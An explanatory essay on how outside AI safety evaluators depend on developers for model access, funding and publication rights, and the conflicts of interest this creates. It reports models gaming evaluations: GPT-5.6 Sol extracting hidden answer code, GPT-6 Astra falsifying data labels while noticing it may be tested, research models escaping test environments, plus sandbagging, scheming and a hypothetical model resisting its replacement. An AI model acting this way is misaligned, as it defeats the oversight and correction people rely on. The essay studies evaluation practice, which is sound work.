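# How third-party AI safety evaluators depend on developers for funding and access

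## Outside safety evaluators and what they need from developers

A third-party safety evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of the safety practices around it, by an organisation outside the company that built the model. Companies that train and release advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called *developers*. The *third-party evaluators* are mostly non-profits and specialist firms, and a few states run *government institutes* that do similar work. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer or the user intended. Much of this work is *pre-deployment evaluation*, done before the public can use the model. At that stage the developer controls every copy, so outsiders can usually test the model only if the developer agrees.

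In an evaluation, testers put a model in a chosen situation, record what it does and score the record by a set rule. Some evaluations measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone gets the best out of it. Others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of the propensity to cause harm, but outside evaluators test both capability and propensity. A capability score comes out too low if the testers don't find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best work, a search called *elicitation*, or if the model *sandbags*, deliberately doing worse than it can. A propensity score comes out too good if the model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

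The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual evaluation methods. The cheapest are automated question sets, where a second model grades the answers. In agent tasks, the model must use tools to do something, such as find a string of text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, human experts try to get harmful help from the model or get round its safeguards. Uplift studies, the slowest method, compare people working with the model to people who have only older tools such as internet search. The institute warns against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone.

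### From first contact to published result

Evaluators and developers settle terms before any testing. OpenAI describes its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit anything they want to publish for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI offers to pay them, though some decline. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers mostly use one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public, so outsiders can seldom check how typical OpenAI's terms are.

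The developer then gives the evaluator access, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The period of access before release is the *testing window*. The evaluator tests a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at a given point in its training, which may differ from the version later released to the public. Testers in biology and cybersecurity often want a *helpful-only model*, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what the model can do. Some evaluators also see the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, while others see only the answers.

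In a June 2026 evaluation, the non-profit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

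METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure, when it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the affected runs, it got 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the post before METR published it.

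Results also reach the public through the *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for outside tests. In September 2026 METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, ran five tasks and drafted a summary. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the text that went into the system card. In that text, METR noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers outside testing of its ability to do AI research in one sentence, which describes the findings as consistent with Anthropic's own determination. Readers have to consult the evaluator's text to judge how far to rely on such a sentence, and that text may come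 late. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks after the date they describe.

### The main evaluators

METR focuses on what models can do on their own and on how a developer might lose control of them. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo's evaluations, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, which cover deception, sabotage and sandbagging.

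SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, using tools such as its Virology Capabilities Test. Irregular tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It was Anthropic's partner in the cyber evaluations that Anthropic halted, according to IT Brief New Zealand, after finding signs that the models being tested might have reached the internet. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave and has announced a mental health evaluation.

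The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of developers' safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, focuses on abilities relevant to national security, mainly cyber attack and biological and chemical weapons.

Developers also test their own models, and they have more access than outside evaluators do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. An outside evaluator with two weeks of API access can run fixed tests and some adversarial ones, but cannot observe training.

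Outside testing of this kind is about four years old. OpenAI began recruiting external experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, and in March 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, reported on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. By METR's chronology, that team became METR in December 2023, a month after the British institute started work. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to *embedded assessments*, in which outside staff work within the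 developer with access to its internal systems, employees and documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's first agreements fell short of its chief executive's pledge.

### Why testing has to stay apart from training

A developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

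Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model accepts correction, meaning that it lets people stop it, change its instructions or retrain it. The evaluator writes 200 scenarios in which an AI agent discovers, partway through a job, that an engineer is about to replace it. The model interferes with the replacement in 60 of them, or 30%. The developer then trains the model on the same 200 scenarios, rewarding it whenever it lets the engineer proceed. When the developer repeats the test, the model interferes in two scenarios, or 1%.

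The model may have come to accept correction in general, or it may have learned to stand aside only when a story contains an engineer and a replacement notice, and would still resist in some other setting. Both explanations predict a score of about 1% on the old scenarios, so the new score gives almost no reason to prefer either. On 200 fresh scenarios of unfamiliar kinds, a model that accepts correction in general should again score about 1%, while one that has only learned the old stories might go back to something like 30%.

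The fresh set works only as a *held-out test*, meaning that the evaluator keeps it from the developer so that nobody can train or tune a model to pass it. A developer can spoil the test without intending to. If it runs ten checkpoints through the test and releases the one that scores best, it has fitted the model to the test without training on any of the questions. Test questions can also leak into training data, which is why Gray Swan, a firm that publishes safety results for released models, keeps its questions private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The AI Security Institute also separates the tasks its staff use to practise elicitation from those they use to score the model, because reusing tasks would overstate what the model can do.

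Keeping tests secret is not enough, because a model that has learned what tests look like in general can pass one it has never seen. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used by developers in production, which trains a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, makes models more inclined to seek reward. Falling rates of visible misbehaviour could therefore mean that models are becoming aligned, or that they are getting better at doing whatever they expect the grader to reward.

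### Six kinds of dependence

Once a model is public, an evaluator can often test it without the developer's help. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Before release, an evaluator may depend on the developer for model access, time, information, money, permission to publish and future work.

An evaluator's access limits what its tests can find. If the developer provides only a model with its safeguards on, the evaluator may mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge. Without the chain of thought, it may miss sandbagging that is visible only there. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors versions that are public or ready for production, and it provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

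The time a developer allows determines which tests an evaluator can run. The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into tiers. Light, automated testing takes a few days, standard testing with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, and the deepest testing, with full red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks. A developer that allows three days has in effect chosen the light tier, which the institute rates low on accuracy, and the evaluator will miss any ability that takes longer to bring out.

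Evaluators also rely on information from developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It used its own tests as a complement. A developer that left out unfavourable scores could lead an honest evaluator to a wrong conclusion, and the evaluator might never find out. Holz makes the same complaint in *Who checks what AI can do?* about the recent cases in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed these cases themselves, and outsiders had no way to discover or verify them.

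An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the findings. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage credit.

If a developer can decide which reports are published, it can approve favorable ones and block critical ones. The public record will then make its models look better than they are, even if every published report is accurate. Contracts can divide control over publication in different ways. *Editorial control* is the evaluator's right to decide what its report says. A *redaction right* is the developer's right to have specified information removed before publication. This right may be limited to trade secrets and security details, or it may be broad enough to let the developer remove conclusions.

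An evaluator that will soon want access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften a harsh finding about the current one, and the developer can replace the evaluator with a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. They also want *cooling-off periods*, which usually bar an evaluator's staff from joining a company for some time after assessing it, and would extend them to moves in the other direction. More than a hundred people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result.

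### Bias, suspicion and thin evidence

None of these pressures proves that a given result is wrong. A result is biased if the developer's influence changed it, meaning that an independent evaluator running the same tests on the same model would have reported something different. Outsiders can rarely show this because they would need either the first draft to compare with the final one or a second evaluator's results on the same checkpoint.

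The appearance of bias is much easier to establish, because it requires only that a reasonable reader has grounds for suspicion. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but also told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Readers have no reason to doubt that the review changed nothing, but they have only METR's word for it. Evaluators can also face suspicion for reasons unrelated to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long backed work on AI risk.

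Even an evaluator with perfect integrity and no ties to the developer can have too little evidence to judge a model. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two of them with visible chain of thought. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it also wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

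The two problems therefore need different remedies. A longer testing window and less recognisable tests might have helped with the Astra result, but new funding rules would not have. Extra weeks with GPT-5.6 Sol would not have removed OpenAI's veto. The problems overlap because the developer usually sets the testing window, so it can limit the evidence without changing the report.

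## Who pays evaluators, and their other ties to developers

Developers run most of the tests in system cards in-house, so those tests need no outside funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. It classed 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped as internal. That leaves about 166 external evaluations, or roughly two per card, compared with nearly five internal ones.

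The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards. Their money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and in some cases from the developers they were helping to evaluate. The researchers found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This does not show that any funder influenced a result, since funding would be concentrated in any field that interests only a handful of foundations. But several evaluators could lose funding at once if one donor changed its mind.

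The map covers only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so the real network is probably denser. A count of evaluations gives an afternoon's automated question set the same weight as three weeks of red teaming. Even with an average of two evaluations per system card, many cards could have no outside test. Developers also decide what goes into a system card, so the count would miss any outside test they left out.

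Brundage and colleagues describe the outside evaluators as a small number of specialised private organisations, often focused on particular risks, and a small number of government agencies. If one of the specialists ran out of money, there might be nobody else ready to test for the same risk.

### Ways of paying for an evaluation

Philanthropy supports METR, which has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, as Curi reported. Its recent income includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) traces this funding and describes Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main distributor of money for non-profit work on AI.

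The main advantage of foundation money is that foundations have no models to sell, but the money can stop. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on Redwood's tax filings. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it, so revenue figures can exaggerate a drop in funding, but the fall in assets suggests that Redwood was spending its savings. An evaluator in that position would find it hard to turn down a developer's money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for the field and proposes that developers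 pay into a common fund instead.

Developers can also fund evaluators directly. OpenAI offers fees to its assessors, and it paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The assessors' fees do not depend on their findings, so a favorable report earns them no more than a harsh one, but they still have an incentive to keep the developer as a client. Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $5 million and earns $2 million of it from one developer. If it writes a harsh report, it still collects this year's $2 million, but the developer can hire someone else next year. The evaluator's managers edit the report knowing that they would then have to find 40% of their budget elsewhere or dismiss staff.

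*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when a developer pays them or buys other services from them. It points to operating conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025, which cover recusal and pay that depends on results. Recusal, in which a person with a conflict steps aside from an assessment, works for someone who has a friend at the developer or used to work there, but it can't work for a whole organisation that needs the developer's fees to stay open.

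Developers can also compensate evaluators with free use of their models, which METR accepts. METR describes its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 as done under an "unpaid agreement", which is best read as meaning that no money changed hands. Gyges objects that usage credit is the main product developers sell, and that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if resold, though Gyges is sure METR would never resell it.

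The objection is stronger for credit that supports an evaluator's other research than for credit that covers only the model calls in a pre-deployment test. Credit for other research saves the evaluator money it would otherwise have spent, and the developer could withdraw it. Credit for the test calls leaves the evaluator no better off, and without it the evaluator would have to give its donors' money to the company it is assessing. A report that gave the value of each kind separately would let readers judge how much the evaluator could lose.

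Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer can't punish the British or American institute by cancelling a contract. But governments can cut the institutes' budgets, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has reason to avoid a public quarrel with them. Public money also matters to private evaluators. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that there is little commercial demand for tests of severe risks, and that such testing needs political support through grants, state contracts and rules that use the results.

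Evaluators gain when legislators require evaluations. Leicht points out that the donors behind many prominent evaluators also fund policy organisations that campaign for such requirements. These organisations are in effect asking for work for evaluators that share their donors. Evaluators run as businesses can have the same conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, was involved in drafting SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says that this conflict was eventually resolved, but that it had arguably reduced support for the bill a good deal by then.

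### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

An evaluator may also earn money from the developer's products, apart from any fee for testing them. The largest case so far is Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Anthropic's model Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, according to the announcement.

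Nine months later Anthropic chose the same firm to evaluate its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) calls these sums commitments, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. Because the sums are investments in capacity, they don't show what Anthropic will pay for any one assessment.

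Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The company would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

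A month after the deal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's criteria for evaluators, which include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. The meaning of "depend" determines whether Accenture qualifies. Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients and would survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small non-profit that lived on a developer's fees might not survive losing that developer. In that sense, Accenture is one of the more independent evaluators Anthropic could have found.

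Accenture, Faculty's parent company, has a stake in Claude's reputation. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were weak, or that the model deceived its users, its report would damage a product that Accenture recommends to clients and has trained tens of thousands of people to install. Pooled or government funding, the remedy Anthropic favours, would not remove this conflict of interest, because Accenture would still be selling Claude even if somebody else paid Faculty's fee.

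Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less reliant on Claude, since a client put off by a bad report could move to OpenAI's models with Accenture's help. But a harsh report on one partner would help another, and the same conflict would arise if Faculty later assessed OpenAI. Reuters reported that the two companies plan to work with other developers and evaluators in similar ways.

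Accenture can hire on a scale that non-profits can't match, and Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Large firms can also separate their assessors from their sales staff. Anyone judging a report from Faculty would want to know whether a bad finding could affect the pay of the people who wrote it, and whether they answer to managers with targets for selling Claude.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

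An evaluator can refuse all money from developers and still be linked to them through its donors. Gyges argues that this is true of METR. Gyges writes that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient paid for the RAND programme that gave METR its $10 million. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof of one.

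The claim about the investment is right at least for the past. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and for years the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, among the investors. The announcement doesn't show what he holds now or who would benefit from it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, expects defenders of the evaluators to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles.

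Such a transfer would matter, though less than it may seem to. A donor who has given shares away for good no longer gets richer when Anthropic does. The charity that holds them still has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises, and some of that money might go to evaluators. But this influence is indirect. For it to soften a report, the evaluator's staff would have to know about the holding, expect their report to move the share price, and expect the donor to mind if the price fell. Donors who pay for safety testing out of fear of AI might well be more annoyed by a report that went easy on a developer than by one that lowered the price.

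The organisations also have ties through their staff. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient, according to Gyges. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is now at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work. Bak-Coleman adds examples from other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

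These moves create different pressures. Someone who has left a developer may keep shares in it, and selling them ends that interest, but old friendships last longer. An evaluator's employee who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to please it now, a problem that cooling-off periods address. A board member who once advised another evaluator has no obvious reason to favour a developer, but because of such a tie, a reader might want to slightly discount any agreement between METR and Transluce about a model.

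METR itself disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. EconoTimes has since reported a closer arrangement, in which Anthropic supplies six METR employees with company equipment and workspace (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Even a strict funding policy doesn't cover ties like these, because no money passes between the people concerned.

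### What the critics claim and how evaluators reply

Gyges was responding to Amodei's pledge, which named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is absurd. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic could revoke any power METR has, and METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, to watch a company that employs thousands. Gyges also compares METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were auditing. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under that standard, and proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

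The complaints about size and authority would stand even if a neutral body covered METR's whole budget. Only the accounting standard concerns independence, and it is fair to raise because the developers themselves talk of "auditors". Accounting firms can meet it because they have enough accountants to replace one who has a conflict of interest. METR, with 35 people, has much less room to do that.

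Bak-Coleman objects to the structure of the links between AI companies, their investors, charities associated with effective altruism, and the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. He mapped these links just after the forum called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity linked them to an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

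Bak-Coleman borrows his test of independence from METR. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field and doubts that the field would pass. He made his map with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, and such a map can make a former advisory role look as important as a large grant. It cannot show that a donor or a friend changed any report, and he does not say that one did. But he judges independence by what a reasonable outsider would perceive, and the map is relevant evidence on that point.

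One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had finished. That timing rules out the concern that he already held the seat while his spouse was investigating, but METR's reply does not establish whether talks about it had begun before the investigation ended.

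According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials also reply more generally that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked for developers are well placed to test their models. This reply has considerable merit, because drawing out a model's capabilities takes skill, and a tester without that skill will underrate a dangerous model, however independent the tester is. But the reply explains why the ties exist without showing that they are harmless. A small profession can still keep people off cases that involve a spouse or recent employer, and it can publish its reasons when it decides not to.

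METR has also rejected the role that Gyges accuses it of failing to fill. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. This answers the charge that METR oversold itself in those years. The statement is a weaker defense now that Anthropic has presented METR as a check on Anthropic's conduct, and Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

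METR's behaviour when it has something awkward to report is better evidence than any of these statements. METR opens *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to start there, though it helped that the contract gave METR the right to disclose that redactions had been made. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. With evidence that ambiguous, a little sympathy for Anthropic's staff might influence a judgement, and nobody outside the two organisations could check.

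### Which way a bias would run

Gyges fears that METR will be too soft on Anthropic. Most worries about payment likewise assume that developers want good news and that evaluators who depend on them will supply it. Other critics suspect evaluators with ties to effective altruism of exaggerating the dangers. The same finding can't both understate and exaggerate the dangers, and the worry about payment depends on whether developers do want good news.

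Leicht argues that alarming results about capability often suit everyone involved. A report that a model can plan, scheme or break into a computer network attracts press and social media attention, which helps the evaluator. Investors and customers also see it as a sign that the model is powerful, which helps the developer. He thinks tests that found worrying degrees of scheming strengthened OpenAI's claim to be on course for human-level AI. Developers can get this effect without pressuring evaluators, by giving access to those whose tests produce striking results and featuring those results in their system cards. The public record would then favour dramatic results even if every evaluator were honest.

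He sees less reward for careful work on propensity. An evaluator can get a headline by showing that a model sometimes deceives its user, and the headline is nearly as good if the rate is 1% as if it is 50%. Measuring the rate properly takes far more work and attracts little extra attention.

A developer can welcome alarming results only as long as they have no consequences for it. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass particular tests before release, and evaluators rarely said whether a model should be released at all. He thought this untenable. He argued that if the results showed serious danger, evaluators should have been demanding that developers stop, and that if they showed only a trend to watch, the dramatic tone was unjustified and would make people discount later warnings. Once a high score triggers a delay or expensive safeguards, whether by law or under the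 company's own policy, the developer would rather the score were low.

The likely direction of bias therefore depends on the finding. A developer may welcome a finding that its model is very good at cyberattacks if the same report calls its safeguards adequate. It gains nothing from a finding that the safeguards failed within an hour, or that its managers ignored their own rules. Donors' interests can be similarly mixed. If a donor fears AI but also holds shares in a developer, evidence of great capability might confirm his fears and help his investment, while evidence that the company cannot control its models would confirm his fears and hurt his investment. The reports that deserve the most suspicion are those that rate a model's capabilities highly but are vague about whether anyone can contain them.

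Recent reports do not fit either simple account well. METR published both the most alarming and the most reassuring of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and called neither robust. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data at a low rate, a result favorable to OpenAI, but declined to treat this as substantial evidence of alignment. These are only two cases, and evaluators choose their words with particular care when they know critics are watching.

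The conclusion that the evidence is inadequate and more evaluation is needed benefits an evaluator no matter who funds it. Both of those reports pointed toward this conclusion, and for good reasons. But it also brings an evaluator longer testing windows and larger grants, and policy groups that share its donors can cite it when they call for mandatory testing. Readers should check the reasons given for it as closely as they would check those given for a finding that a model is safe.

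The best way to find out which biases are real would be to have evaluators with different funders test the same checkpoint for the same risk. If a donor-funded non-profit, a consulting firm paid by the developer and a government institute repeatedly disagreed, each in the direction that suited its funder, that would be evidence of bias. Such comparisons are seldom possible because there are about two outside evaluations per system card, often from specialists in different risks.

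## Negotiating access to a model before its release

An evaluator that has secured funding must still negotiate access to the model. Either side can make the first approach. METR publishes proposals that any developer can take up, while a member of Anthropic's staff initiated a recent red-teaming exercise inside the company, according to METR. The developer decides whether and when to test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build advanced models, describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

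The two sides then sign several documents, or one contract that covers the same terms. A non-disclosure agreement lists what the evaluator must keep secret. An engagement letter sets the scope, such as which model the evaluator will test and for which risks. Rules of engagement limit what testers may do to the developer's systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the legal safeguards that protect a developer. The agreement also has to override any of the developer's usual terms of use that forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because red teams make such attempts.

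METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a 2026 pilot with four developers. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements behind it, describes a private report for each company as well as the public one. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could use publicly, but none could veto the public report. A company could also leave without explanation at any point before it had approved such information, an option METR calls a silent exit. Readers therefore wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

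Evaluators also adopt many secrecy practices of their own. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes, and new employees practise on mock questions designed to draw out secrets. METR also considers it a slip to confirm that it doesn't have access to something. This is sensible, because if staff denied having a company's model on Monday and declined to comment on Thursday, a listener could guess that METR had received it in between. But the rule also means that the public is unlikely to hear from METR when a developer refuses it access.

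### Why the developer has the stronger hand

If the talks fail, the developer releases its model on the planned date, with its own tests in the system card. The evaluator has to wait until the public can use the model, which is too late for its findings to affect the release. It may also have spent months building tests that it can't run before then. Where no law requires an outside evaluation, the developer loses almost nothing by ending the talks, and both sides know it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* listed companies' willingness to give the necessary access among the things that would decide whether METR took on formal audits.

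METR has been unusually frank about how depending on developers affects its work. It wrote that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this was part of why it offered the silent exit in the 2026 pilot. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but an evaluator with more power might have looked for evidence to support those claims. Readers can't learn of this restraint from a statement about redactions, because it happens before anyone redacts anything.

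A developer that refused all outside evaluators would now have to explain itself. Anthropic and other companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the European Union's Code of Practice calls for its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access. But these pledges help evaluators as a group more than any single evaluator, because they don't oblige a company to accept a particular one. If METR asks for too much, a developer can keep its promise by inviting another evaluator.

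### What the evaluator should ask for

Ordinary API access lets an evaluator use the model as any customer would. It suits checking whether the safeguards work, since an evaluator that tested only an unguarded model might wrongly conclude that the public could get its most dangerous answers. It is a poor way to measure capability, partly because the model refuses some requests and partly because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, rate limits may leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

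A helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, lets evaluators measure knowledge that refusals would hide. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 hard virology questions correctly and refuses the other 95. It could know the answers to only those 5 or to all 100. If the helpful-only version gets 80 right, the safeguards are holding back a great deal of knowledge, and the risk depends heavily on how easily someone could break them. The developer can get part of the same effect by letting testers switch off its safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

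A model's chain of thought can expose sandbagging and prevent false alarms. When an agent deletes a company's backup files, it looks like sabotage until the agent's reasoning shows that it mistook them for temporary copies. However, the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what drives its behaviour.

Access to several checkpoints lets an evaluator see when in training a behaviour appeared or vanished. If an evaluator has only one early checkpoint, its findings may not apply to the released model. METR had only an earlier checkpoint when it tested GPT-4.5, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

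The next level of access is to the model's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. Most evaluators see only the chosen token. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering yes when asked for a yes or no on whether to disable a monitoring system. An evaluator that asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a yes, and might report that the model is safe in this respect. It would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. With *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of those token probabilities, it could read the 1 in 10,000 chance from a single request. A chance that small still matters a lot to a company running millions of copies of the model. The method is much harder to apply to long agent tasks, in which a model can reach the same bad result by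 many different routes.

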